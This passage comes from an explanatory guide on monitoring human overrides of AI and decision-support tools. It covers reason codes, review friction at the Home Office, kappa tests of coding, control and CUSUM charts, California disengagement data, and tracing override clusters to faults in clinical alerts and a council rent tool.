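Fear of blame is harder to measure. Most of the options on the Riyadh menu recorded who had taken responsibility, and physicians' comments often did the same, as in "allowed by doctor". Staff chose "Consulted physician, OK received" 14,389 times. These answers would protect staff if their decisions were later questioned, but staff may also have chosen them because the menu offered little else. Alsaidan and colleagues recommend guaranteeing confidentiality when analysts study the entries, which suggests that they take the fear seriously, though they did not test for it.

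Reviewers may also come up with a reason after they have decided. Suppose a caseworker talks to an applicant, believes her, and decides to override the tool's refusal. The caseworker has to enter a reason on the form, so she searches the file and finds that the payroll data is two months old. Code I1 accurately describes the case, but the old data played no part in her decision. This does little harm when the codes are used to find faults, because the data really is out of date. It does more harm when an analyst uses the codes to work out which faults lead caseworkers to override, or when the caseworker finds nothing and picks a plausible code.

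### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

If a reviewer must write an explanation to reject an output but can accept it with one click, the tool discourages overrides. The UK Home Office has a tool like this, called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends the immigration cases staff should consider next, and for what action. The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of its training materials through freedom of information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials had to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and had longer to change a rejection. The group argues that officials with heavy caseloads will be tempted to approve recommendations without examining them.

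The Home Office gave a different account to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) records the department's statement that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. The department also said that IPIC follows written rules and is not a trained model. After accepting a recommendation, staff must enter the action in a separate casework system, so accepting one takes effort too.

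The two accounts are compatible, since a department can encourage rejections in its guidance and still make each one slower to record. Privacy International's evidence concerns the form's design and doesn't establish how many rejections the form prevents. The Home Office could measure this by making the explanation optional for a random half of its teams and comparing the two groups' rejection rates.

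Privacy International filed a complaint with the ICO in August 2025, alleging that "design nudges" push caseworkers towards accepting recommendations (*Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). The ICO does not appear to have published a ruling by early December 2026. The tool is still part of the immigration system, and *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, lists it among those that the system is trialling or using.

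Suppose a compulsory explanation raises reviewers' reluctance to override, *c*, from 0.88 to 1.2 and leaves their ability to spot errors unchanged. Under the signal detection formulas from the first section, they would catch about 300 of the 800 errors instead of 400, and override about 175 correct outputs instead of 368. The share of overrides that flag a real error would rise from 52% to 63%, so the log would look more reliable even though about 100 more errors got through.

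Some designers add this friction on purpose. The kidney disease alert included a reason field partly so that doctors would have to justify ignoring the alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors who saw the alert signed orders in line with its advice more often than doctors who did not (49.9% versus 34.6%). The trial doesn't separate the effect of the reason field from the effect of the rest of the alert. Doctors could also avoid the field by choosing "remind me next visit", and in 18 cases they postponed the alert again at a later visit. This friction is easiest to justify when the advice is nearly always right, but an override log is also least necessary in that situation.

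Staff may stop reporting faults if reporting them is too hard. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) concerns Helios, a watch-list system that the ICO does not describe as AI. A dedicated team had corrected errors in the previous system in real time, but Helios launched in October 2024 with no dedicated channel for reporting them. Managers also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify which record needed correcting. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. The Home Office acknowledged that staff may have left other errors unreported because they didn't know how to report them. An analyst who saw few reports from such a system could easily conclude that its data was accurate.

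### Ways to get better reasons

The simplest remedy is to ask for one click whether the reviewer accepts or overrides the AI's output, and to make written comments optional. This reduces both the difference in effort between the two choices and the number of junk entries. However, the remaining comments come from reviewers with the time or motivation to write, so they can reveal a fault but can't show how common it is.

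Alsaidan and colleagues recommend removing the option to give no reason, but this is risky. Physicians in a hurry would probably choose "physician approved override" instead, and the log would look complete without containing any more information. A blank at least shows analysts where data is missing. Alsaidan and colleagues also suggest tailoring the options to each type of alert and training staff to document their reasons, which would give physicians better choices.

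Asking reviewers to explain a random share of their acceptances provides information that an override log lacks. But if every override still needs a written explanation, this barely reduces the difference in effort between accepting and overriding. Suppose an explanation takes one minute and the council asks for one on 10% of acceptances. Reviewers then spend an average of six seconds writing per acceptance and 60 seconds per override.

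A fairer method is for the software to select 10% of cases before the caseworker decides, and to ask for a written sentence whatever the decision. If the council handles 1,000 recommendations a month and caseworkers override 80, it will collect about 92 explanations of acceptances and eight of overrides, for 100 minutes of work. The other 72 overrides will have only a code, which is a loss if the council learns about new faults mainly from written comments. It could compensate by selecting a larger share of cases.

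When reviewers accept an output, the question should be "What did you check?" because "Why did you accept?" encourages them to say that it looked right. Someone can check an answer such as "Payslip of 3 May matches the income figure" against the file.

Feedback may give staff a reason to answer carefully. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Why do users override alerts?* that clinicians will write more substantive comments if they expect someone to use them promptly, though they did not test this. The council could tell its caseworkers each month which faults they had reported and which it had repaired. Most of the work would be in the repairs, and asking for comments without acting on them would probably make later comments worse. Feedback can also distort the data, because caseworkers who have just heard about stale payroll figures will look for more of them. Analysts should record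 the date of each announcement, as they would for a change to the code list.

Follow-up interviews are the most direct way to check a code, but they take the most time. Each month the council could select 20 overrides at random and interview the caseworkers within two days. Before mentioning the code, the interviewer would show the caseworker the saved screen and ask what they noticed first. At 15 minutes each, the interviews would take five hours of caseworkers' time and at least as much of the interviewer's. If the reason given doesn't match the code in six of the 20 interviews, the best estimate is that 30% of codes are unreliable, but with so few interviews the true figure could be from about 12% to 54%.

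Interviews have their own biases. A caseworker has had two days to think of a better explanation and may worry about admitting to a careless choice. Interviews also require someone to identify the caseworker, which makes it hard to promise confidentiality. The person who holds the key to the coded identities could arrange the interviews and pass on only the answers.

### Coding free text afterwards

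Reviewers can explain their reasons in their own words if someone else sorts the comments into categories later. This spares busy reviewers the sorting and lets analysts add categories the designers didn't foresee. Two researchers sorted the 98 comments on the kidney disease alert by hand. Vanderbilt University Medical Center, in Tennessee, collected 85,886 comments in a year, far too many to sort by hand.

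Liu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could summarise the Vanderbilt comments. They chose eight alerts with 3,919 comments, after filtering out blanks, single characters, entries such as "n/a" and "ok", and anything that looked like a password. Two physicians and GPT-4 each summarised the comments on every alert. Five experts then rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing whether a physician or GPT-4 had written them.

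| Quality | GPT-4 | Physicians | P value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clarity | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.176 |
| Completeness | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.001 |
| Accuracy | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.499 |
| Usefulness | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.011 |

Only the difference in completeness is convincing. The paper's abstract also calls the difference in usefulness significant, but its p-value is above the researchers' own threshold of 0.01, and the difference is a tenth of a point. GPT-4 probably did better on completeness because the task is tedious for people. One physician left out the comments about patients who were up and walking, and the other misread "ambulatory" in those comments as referring to the outpatient clinic.

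The model's weakness was vague categories such as "specific medical circumstances", which give a repair team nothing to work on. A physician's summary, by contrast, identified an inaccurate time check in an alert about blood tests. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since Liu and colleagues estimated that a later version of GPT-4 could summarise a year of comments on 195 alerts for $8.17.

A summary lists the reasons that appear in the comments but doesn't assign each comment to a category, so nobody can use it to count cases or find the files in which reviewers gave a particular reason. A model can also categorize the comments, but someone then has to test whether it does so correctly.

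### Testing the coding with Cohen's kappa

In the usual test, two people first code the same comments independently. For example, two of the council's analysts might each sort 200 comments into input faults, output faults and everything else.

| | Second analyst: input | Second analyst: output | Second analyst: else | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First analyst: input | 72 | 11 | 17 | 100 |
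| First analyst: output | 5 | 45 | 10 | 60 |
| First analyst: else | 3 | 4 | 33 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 60 | 60 | 200 |

The two analysts agree on 72 + 45 + 33 = 150 comments, or 75%. They would agree on some comments even if each assigned codes at random, using the three groups at the same rates as here. The first analyst chooses "input" for 50% of comments and the second for 40%, so by chance they would both choose it for 0.50 × 0.40 = 20%. The same calculation gives 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% for "output" and 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% for "else". The expected agreement by chance is therefore 20% + 9% + 6% = 35%.

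Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders achieve. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.75 - 0.35}{1 - 0.35} \approx 0.62$$

In a pilot, the two pharmacists in Riyadh also scored 0.62 on whether the software had displayed each alert appropriately, and 0.71 on whether the override was appropriate. Alsaidan and colleagues describe both as substantial agreement. But in the council's example, analysts with a kappa of 0.62 disagree about one comment in four. The largest disagreement in the table is over 17 comments that the first analyst called input faults and the second put under "else". The analysts should start by reading those comments together, then rewrite the definitions and code a new batch.

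Kappa depends on how common each category is. If both analysts put 90% of comments in one group and 10% in another, they would be expected to agree on 82% of comments by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44, so analysts should report the full table along with the score. Kappa also measures only whether analysts interpret the words in the same way. Two analysts could agree that "will monitor" is a plan, even if the prescriber never ordered the test.

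The same calculation can compare a language model with a human coder, as long as the test comments weren't used to write the model's instructions. *Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients* (2026) describes using ChatGPT on a different kind of short clinical text, the complaints that bring patients to an emergency department. Two reviewers sorted 2,000 cases by whether the patient seemed able to make decisions, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers used the same 2,000 cases to refine the model's instructions and to measure its agreement with the reviewers. The measured agreement is probably higher than it would be on new cases, because the researchers could adjust the instructions to fit those 2,000.

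The council can avoid this by having its two analysts code 400 comments and setting 200 of them aside. It would refine the model's instructions on the other 200, then run the model once on the set-aside comments and compare its kappa with each analyst to the analysts' kappa with each other. If the analysts' kappa is 0.62 and the model's is about 0.60 with each of them, the model is roughly as consistent as a third analyst would be. If the model's kappa is only 0.35, people should keep coding the comments until the instructions improve, and the next test will need a fresh set of comments.

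## Spotting unusual patterns in override rates and reasons

Once the reason codes are reasonably reliable, analysts can look for changes over time or differences between places, in either the override rate or the mix of reasons, that are larger than chance would explain. They first choose the denominator for the override rate and set a baseline, then split the records into groups and test each group for change.

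The denominator of an override rate must include only outputs that a reviewer saw. Health record software at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, generated 51 million alert events in the first half of 2023, but about 93% of them were passive or never appeared on a screen. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) counted only alerts that interrupted someone. Dividing by all 51 million would have produced a tiny rate that mostly reflected the number of alerts that interrupted no one.

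The number of outputs also needs watching. Eleven of the clinic's 1,500 or so interruptive alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. Eight were stable, and three had risen sharply. The average override rate was 95.0% for the stable alerts and 95.3% for the rising ones, so reviewers could not have told them apart by the rate alone. One rising alert, which warned that a patient lacked the right isolation precautions for an infection, surged in April 2023, around the time the clinic ended universal masking. Most of its overrides came from a single location.

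The baseline should come from a period of ordinary operation under one model version, and it should stay fixed until there is a known reason to change it. If analysts recalculated it every week, a slow rise in the override rate would raise the baseline too and be harder to detect. Suppose the council shares its rent tool with several neighbouring councils, and their offices together review 1,000 recommendations a week. Over ten ordinary weeks, caseworkers override 768 of 10,000 recommendations, so the baseline is 7.7%.

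Analysts then split the records by model version, office, type of claim, group of applicants and caseworker. They should also separate overridden refusals from overridden approvals, because a rise in one can cancel out a fall in the other. At the Mayo Clinic, splitting the alerts by hospital, staff role and department revealed the same trends as ranking them, but also showed where the overrides came from. Splitting by applicant group matters for fairness, which Gaube and colleagues give as an example of something to monitor across many decisions rather than one at a time.

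### Control charts

Even if nothing changes, the override rate will vary from week to week by chance. A control chart plots each week's rate between two limits that chance alone will rarely cross. With *p* for the baseline and *n* for the number of cases in the week, the limits are

$$p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a week with 1,000 cases, the limits are 0.077 ± 3 × 0.0084, or about 5.2% and 10.2%, so 110 overrides would need an explanation but 95 would not.

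If nothing has changed, about one point in 370 will fall outside the limits by chance, or one false alarm every seven years on a weekly chart. The average number of points before an alarm is called the average run length. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) describes the usual way to compare charts, which is to set them to the same average run length for a stable process and prefer the one with the shorter average run length after a real change.

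Small offices get much weaker protection from the same formula:

| | 1,000 cases a week | 100 cases a week |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lower limit | 5.2% | None |
| Upper limit | 10.2% | 15.7% |
| Chance of an alarm each week if the true rate rises to 11% | 78% | 8% |

A fault that raises the rate to 11% would probably set off an alarm within a week or two at the large scale, but would take about three months on average at the small office. Pooling four weeks of the small office's cases narrows the limits to 3.7% and 11.7%, but analysts then wait a month for each point.

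The small office has no lower limit because the formula gives a negative number. But the formula is only an approximation. By exact calculation, the chance of a week with no overrides is about 1 in 3,000 when the true rate is 7.7%, so such a week is worth investigating. If the true rate fell to 2%, the office would still have a week with no overrides only 13% of the time, so most weeks would look normal.

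When reviewers modify outputs, analysts can chart the size of each change instead of whether there was one. At a hospital in Eindhoven, software outlines organs on scans used to plan radiotherapy, and clinicians correct the outlines. van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, saved 3,093 outlines before and after correction over six months. They looked for single outliers and for nine consecutive outlines on the same side of the usual value. The second rule never flagged the humerus, the upper arm bone, before a software upgrade, but flagged it four times afterward. Clinicians noticed the same decline at the time, so the chart supported their complaints but didn't give an earlier warning.

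The outliers are harder to interpret. For most organs, van Acht and colleagues set the limits at the 2.3rd and 97.7th percentiles of the data they were monitoring, so about 4.6% of values on each measure will fall outside those limits however well the software works. They counted an outline as an outlier only if at least three of four measures agreed, which left 93 outlines, or 3.0%. The figure of 93 is therefore not a count of software faults, and the researchers attributed 12 of those outliers to human error.

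### Falls and slow drift

A fall in the override rate deserves an alert as much as a rise does, because the rate can fall even while errors increase. The model may have improved, or the cases may have become easier. But the screen may also have stopped showing a crucial date, managers may have started requiring a form for each override, or caseworkers may have stopped checking the model's output.

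*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tracked whether staff at two UK hospital trusts agreed with AI findings on chest X-rays more or less often over time. Four staff at each trust reviewed the findings in ten sessions over three months, accepting each output or rejecting it with one of three reason codes. Agreement with the AI stayed steady at one trust and rose at the other, and the researchers suggest the rise was due to growing automation bias. The AI software did not change during the study, and the X-rays were a random sample, so a better model or easier cases are unlikely explanations. But accepting an output meant agreeing with every finding in it, so agreement may have risen because some staff became more tolerant of trivial mistakes. With only four readers at each trust, one person's habits could also have a large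 effect.

An ordinary control chart is poor at detecting slow changes because it judges each week separately. If the rate in the rent example crept up to 8.7% and stayed there, a week would cross the upper limit only about once in six months. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations instead. To watch for a rise of one percentage point, analysts subtract 8.2 from each week's rate, halfway between the baseline and the higher rate, and add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero. With *x* for the week's rate in percent,

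$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 8.2)$$

An alarm level of 3.5 gives roughly the same frequency of false alarms as the ordinary chart. In this example, every week is well within the ordinary limits:

| Week | Override rate | Rate minus 8.2 | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8.5% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 8.9% | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 8.4% | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 9.1% | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 8.8% | 0.6 | 2.7 |
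| 6 | 8.6% | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 9.0% | 0.8 | 3.9 |

The total passes 3.5 in week 7. On average, this chart takes about eight weeks to detect a rise to 8.7%. A second running total, which adds 7.2 minus the week's rate, detects falls in the same way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* recommends CUSUM for small, gradual changes in medical images, which methods that compare time windows tend to miss. The ordinary chart often detects a sudden large jump sooner, so it makes sense to run both.

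### Comparing reasons between offices

The override rate can look normal while the reasons behind it do not. Suppose the small office made 60 of the 768 overrides, and its caseworkers chose code I2 (a relevant fact is missing) for half of them:

| | Code I2 | All overrides | I2 share of overrides | Recommendations reviewed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small office | 30 | 60 | 50.0% | 1,000 |
| Other offices | 70 | 708 | 9.9% | 9,000 |

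The small office's override rate is 6%, which is below average, so a control chart would not flag it. The reporting ratio would. Drug-safety monitors use this statistic because they receive reports of side effects without knowing how many people took each drug. They compare the share of one drug's reports that mention a side effect with the share for all other drugs. Here the ratio is

$$\frac{30/60}{70/708} \approx 5.1$$

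with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.6 to 7.1. Missing facts make up five times as large a share of overrides at the small office as elsewhere, and chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The reporting ratio of about 5 compares I2's share of overrides at the small office with its share elsewhere, so it doesn't mean that facts are missing five times as often. The council also knows how many recommendations each office reviewed, so it can compare rates. Caseworkers chose I2 for 3% of recommendations at the small office and 0.8% elsewhere, a ratio of 3.9. The two ratios can differ much more. If an office used I2 for 0.8% of recommendations, the same as elsewhere, but its manager discouraged most other overrides, I2 could make up half of its overrides. The reporting ratio would again be about 5, although the office had no unusual problem with missing facts.

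A common code can also mask another. Suppose an emergency housing rule leads the small office to make 240 more overrides under code P1, for policies outside the tool. I2 then accounts for 30 of 300 overrides, or 10%, and its reporting ratio drops to 1, even though the office still has 30 overrides for missing facts. Analysts can detect the problem by recalculating the ratio without P1 or by using the rate per recommendation, which is still 3%. Masking is a serious risk with lists like the one in Riyadh, where "Physician approved override" made up 43% of the reasons.

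### Differences between reviewers and changes in cases

Before looking for a missing question on the small office's form, reviewers should check how many caseworkers chose I2. If 26 of the 30 overrides came from one caseworker, that person may be unusually careful, misunderstand the code, or handle most of the claims from large families. Assigning claims at random would rule out the last explanation, because every caseworker would receive a similar mix.

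Some reviewers override more than others even when nothing is wrong. Suppose one caseworker overrides 4% of recommendations and another 11.4%, and each handles half the claims. Together they override 7.7%. If the first takes over 80% of the work, the rate falls to 5.5% without either of them changing. Analysts can avoid this false trend by comparing each reviewer with their own past. Luis and colleagues did this with a model of the form

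$$\log\frac{a_{rs}}{1-a_{rs}} = \alpha_r + \beta s$$

where *a* is the chance that reader *r* accepts an output in session *s*. Each reader has a separate starting level, *α*, and a positive *β* means that acceptance rises from session to session. The model assumes the same trend for all readers, so analysts should also plot them individually.

A change in the mix of cases can also set off a false alarm. Suppose caseworkers override 20% of recommendations for self-employed applicants and 5% for everyone else. When 18% of applicants are self-employed, the overall override rate is 7.7%. If redundancies double that share to 36%, the rate rises to 10.4% and crosses the upper limit, even though neither the tool nor the caseworkers have changed.

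A risk-adjusted chart compares the observed rate with the rate expected for the week's mix of cases. Luis and colleagues used this method to monitor the AI's findings, but the steps would be the same for readers' overrides. They estimated the chance of each finding from the patient's age and sex, then kept a running total of the evidence that the odds had doubled or halved. To set the alarm level, they simulated 5,000 stable series and chose a level that about 5% of them crossed.

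However, adjusting the expected override rate for each group can hide failures that were there from the start. Once the expected rate for self-employed applicants is 20%, a rate of 20% won't stand out on the chart, even if the tool has always failed those applicants. The baseline rates for each group therefore need a separate review, which can start with the highest.

### Many comparisons, and groups nobody named

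Splitting the records produces a lot of charts. If there are 200 charts and each averages one false alarm per 370 points, the council should expect a false alarm about every two weeks. Staff who keep investigating false alarms will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a common way to limit false alarms when monitoring many charts. For each chart, analysts calculate a p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme if nothing had changed, and sort the values from smallest to largest. If they have 200 charts and will tolerate 10% false alarms among those they flag, they compare the smallest p-value with 0.1/200, or 0.0005, the second with 0.001, the third with 0.0015, and so on. They find the last p-value below its threshold and flag that chart and every chart before it. Some overrides need investigating the same day, without waiting for a test, such as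 one where a caseworker reports that the tool nearly caused an unlawful eviction.

The faults may also affect a group that nobody thought to chart, such as self-employed applicants who send scanned bank statements. Software can search the saved inputs for combinations of features with unusually high or low override rates. But ten yes-or-no features, combined up to three at a time, define 1,160 groups, and testing them all at the usual 5% level would produce about 58 false discoveries.

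The council can guard against chance patterns by searching a random half of the cases and testing only the most promising groups on the other half. If caseworkers overrode 30% of recommendations for the scanned-statement group in the first half and 28% in the second, the pattern is probably real, but if the second figure is 9%, the first was probably due to chance. The search should use only information recorded before the caseworker's decision, because a field that staff fill in only after an override would "predict" overrides perfectly.

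Even a pattern that passes this test only shows where to look. Aaron and colleagues found that the number of comments on an alert did not reveal whether it was faulty.

### Why California's self-driving figures cannot rank companies

Comparisons become much less reliable when the records come from different organisations. California's last set of annual disengagement reports covers December 2024 to November 2025, when companies drove more than 9 million test miles, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The campaign group Consumer Watchdog compared three companies in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*:

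| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog called Nuro's results unsuccessful and said it was frightening that Uber planned to launch robotaxis with Nuro's technology. The differences between the companies' disengagement rates are too large to be chance. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, but its true average is probably between 39,000 and 99,000 miles per disengagement, well above Waymo's. That doesn't mean Zoox's cars are three times as safe as Waymo's.

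*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that data collected for monitoring can support a comparison between companies only if disengagements measure safety, the cars have similar opportunities to fail in similar conditions, and the companies record events in the same way. California's data meet none of these conditions. A mile on an empty suburban road offers fewer chances to fail than a mile in central San Francisco, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the reports did not record the type of road. They also left out journeys under deployment permits, which a company needs before it can charge for passenger rides. Waymo has such a permit and, according to the California State Assembly, drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025.

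The companies did not count the same events either. According to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), the reporting requirement was too imprecise to produce uniform reports. Some companies left out takeovers they later judged unnecessary, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* found, while others reported routine ones. The incentives were also poor, because a company that told its test drivers to take over at the slightest doubt would run safer tests but publish a worse figure.

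Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these problems. Nuro had 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024. At that rate, it would have had about 77 in 2025, but it had 244. Something clearly changed, and the figures are a good reason to ask Nuro whether it was the software, the vehicle, the routes or the instructions to drivers.

An overall rate can also hide a specific failure. A rate of 19,234 miles per disengagement, for example, doesn't show how Waymo's robotaxis handle construction zones. In late 2026 the California DMV barred them from freeways after some drove through construction zones, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

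In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV said it dropped the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". A company now has to report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. This removes routine takeovers from the count but may also remove useful ones. If a car misreads a construction zone while all its components are working, for example, the company might decide that no system failure occurred.

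The new rule on hard braking leaves companies less room for judgement. During testing, they must report any braking on roads with a limit of at least 35 miles per hour that exceeds 5 metres per second squared for half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second. They must also report miles driven under both testing and deployment permits, which gives analysts a better basis for calculating rates. Monthly reports began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). The DMV does not appear to have published any of this data by early December 2026, so the 2025 disengagement figures are the latest available.

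## Tracing a cluster of overrides to its cause

An unusual pattern gives investigators a set of cases to examine, but they still have to find out what went wrong. Suppose the council's search flagged self-employed applicants who send scanned bank statements. Over three months, the rent tool made 500 recommendations about these applicants, and caseworkers overrode 140 of them, or 28%, compared with a baseline of 7.7%. The cause could be the model, the scans, the screen, the council's policies or the way caseworkers apply them.

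### From the alarm to a confirmed fault

The investigator starts with a random sample of the records, because the newest or most angrily worded ones may all come from one bad week or one exasperated caseworker. Aaron and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen comments for each hospital alert they examined, or all of them if there were fewer. If a fault accounts for 5% of a large set of overrides, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including an example of it, but the chance falls to 39% if the fault accounts for only 1%. Suppose the council's investigator reads a random 50 of the 140 overrides. In 32 of them, the applicant had moved money from their own savings account, and the caseworker had subtracted it from their income.

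The next step is to reconstruct the tool's input from the data saved at the time. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (2026) recommends keeping a locked version of the model for each release, with a record of the data and software behind it. Changes to data preparation, thresholds or the links between systems can alter an output even if the model stays the same. In the council's case, the saved text shows that the scanning software had dropped a narrow column from the statements that labelled transfers between accounts. Without those labels, the tool counted the transfers as income.

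The investigator then compares the tool's behaviour with its specification, which excludes such transfers from income. Many caseworkers had chosen O1, the code for an output that breaks a rule the tool should apply. But the tool's rule is correct and failed only because the tool never received the label, so the investigator records an input fault.

Sometimes the system follows its specification and the specification is wrong. At Partners Healthcare, an alert reminded clinicians to check blood levels of cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system. It also fired for patients who used cyclosporine eye drops, which need no such check. Because the rule worked as written, Aaron and colleagues classed it as "not broken, but could be improved". *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, by Wright, Ai and colleagues, collected 68 faults from 14 US health organisations. In 14 cases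 someone had built a sound design incorrectly, for example by typing the wrong age limit. In 11 the design itself was at fault, so checking the software against its specification would not have revealed the problem.

Interviews can reveal facts about the work that no log contains. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that asked doctors to assign each inpatient to a "primary team". A user at one hospital complained that it was unhelpful. The researchers contacted the user and learned that the hospital was too small to have such teams, so the alert had been firing for every patient there. The council's investigator might learn from interviews that caseworkers in two offices always look for savings transfers because a trainer once told them to, while caseworkers elsewhere rarely do.

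To reproduce the fault, the investigator runs the saved cases through the same version of the tool and checks that it gives the same recommendations. The investigator then restores the missing labels, changes nothing else, and runs the cases again. Suppose 29 of the 32 recommendations change from refusal to approval. It is also worth testing the reverse, by printing and scanning 50 electronic statements that the tool handled correctly and checking whether the error appears. If adding the suspected cause produces the error and removing it eliminates the error, few other explanations remain.

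Finally, the investigator searches for the same fault in the 360 claims where caseworkers accepted the recommendation. Suppose 90 of those claims contain unlabelled transfers, and restoring the labels changes the recommendation in 41. Those 41 applicants probably received wrong decisions, none of which appear in the override log.

The search should also cover other systems that share the faulty part. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults in which software ignored or mishandled the way a patient takes a drug. The cyclosporine alert was one of them, and clinicians' comments exposed it. The same mistake can also silence an alert. Timolol is a beta blocker, a type of drug often given to heart patients, but it also comes as eye drops for glaucoma. Several organisations had alerts that recommended a beta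 blocker for heart patients who weren't taking one. Their drug lists included the eye drops, so the alerts didn't fire for patients who took only those, and there were no overrides to record. Wright and colleagues recommend searching for every list that contains both a form of a drug that acts on the whole body and a form that doesn't.

After a repair, the investigator should recheck the affected cases as well as the totals. When Partners excluded eye drops from the cyclosporine alert, the number of alerts did not fall significantly, but the correction was still right for the patients concerned.

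### Which alerts to investigate first

Most organisations do not have time to go through six steps for every alert. The Partners study tested whether comments could show where to start. Of the 282 rules, 120 had at least ten override comments. For these, one researcher checked a sample of 4,868 comments against patients' charts, stored data and the rules' logic. A second researcher reviewed the findings for each rule, and the two settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 62 rules broken, 13 improvable and 45 sound.

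Aaron and colleagues then ranked the 120 rules in three ways to see which put the 75 faulty ones nearest the top. The first and simplest ranking used the share of alerts that received a comment. The second used the share of comments containing words or punctuation that suggested annoyance. For the third, a researcher labelled ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not, then used the labelled comments to train a simple classifier, a program that learns which words are typical of each group.

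| Ranking by | AUC | Faulty rules in the top 20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Frequency of comments | 0.487 | 8 |
| Angry wording | 0.723 | 16 |
| Classifier | 0.738 | 17 |

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of faulty rules found against the share of sound rules wrongly included, as someone works down the ranked list. The AUC is the chance that the list ranks a randomly chosen faulty rule above a randomly chosen sound one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average. With 75 faulty rules and 45 sound ones, there are 3,375 pairs. The angry-wording list put about 2,440 of them in the right order, and the classifier about 50 more.

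Ranking by frequency did no better than chance, and its top 20 contained fewer faulty rules than the 12 or so expected from a random order. One likely reason is that clinicians often use the comment box to record something about the patient, so an alert that works correctly can still collect many comments. The other two results are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers developed their word list from the same comments they tested it on and had used comments to find the faults.

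Partners decided that the classifier's small advantage didn't justify the labelling. The average comment was 25 characters long, so staff could read them all. The team that maintains the alerts began to receive a daily email with every comment from the previous day, and the angry ones were highlighted.

Angry comments help to rank alerts, but factual details do more to explain the fault. One alert recommended a beta blocker for patients with coronary artery disease who weren't already taking one. A clinician responded "you are stupid", which gave the investigators nothing to check. Another wrote "On carvedilol!!!!!!!", which identified the drug that the rule had missed. Carvedilol is a beta blocker, but the drug database listed it under "alpha/beta blocker", a class that the rule didn't include. Another clinician wrote that the potassium alert found no potassium on file "but there was a K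 done!", which suggested a problem with how the software read laboratory results.

Partners added the missing class to the carvedilol rule but also changed several other things, so the researchers could not measure the correction's effect. The 162 rules they left out may include some that failed to fire when they should have, which would leave few alerts to comment on.

### A defect or a changed environment

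Overrides can rise sharply while the software works as before. At the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues first showed the most overridden alerts to a panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff. The panel could explain the eight alerts that had been stable. For example, an alert about unverified home medications had a 99% override rate because it appeared when doctors opened the list before pharmacists had finished their part. The panel attributed four of the eight to regulatory requirements, so a high override rate was not enough reason to remove them.

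The panel didn't recognise the alert about infection precautions that had surged in April 2023, so two smaller groups investigated it. The technical group examined how the alert worked and found no logic errors and no changes to the live software during the study period. The other group, which included clinicians and managers from the worst-affected site, found several explanations outside the software. The clinic now required masks only around high-risk patients. The alert's designers had meant it for infection-control administrators, but a later version also interrupted bedside nurses, who felt this monitoring wasn't their job. Many nurses at the site were new, and its patients and infection rules were more complex than elsewhere.

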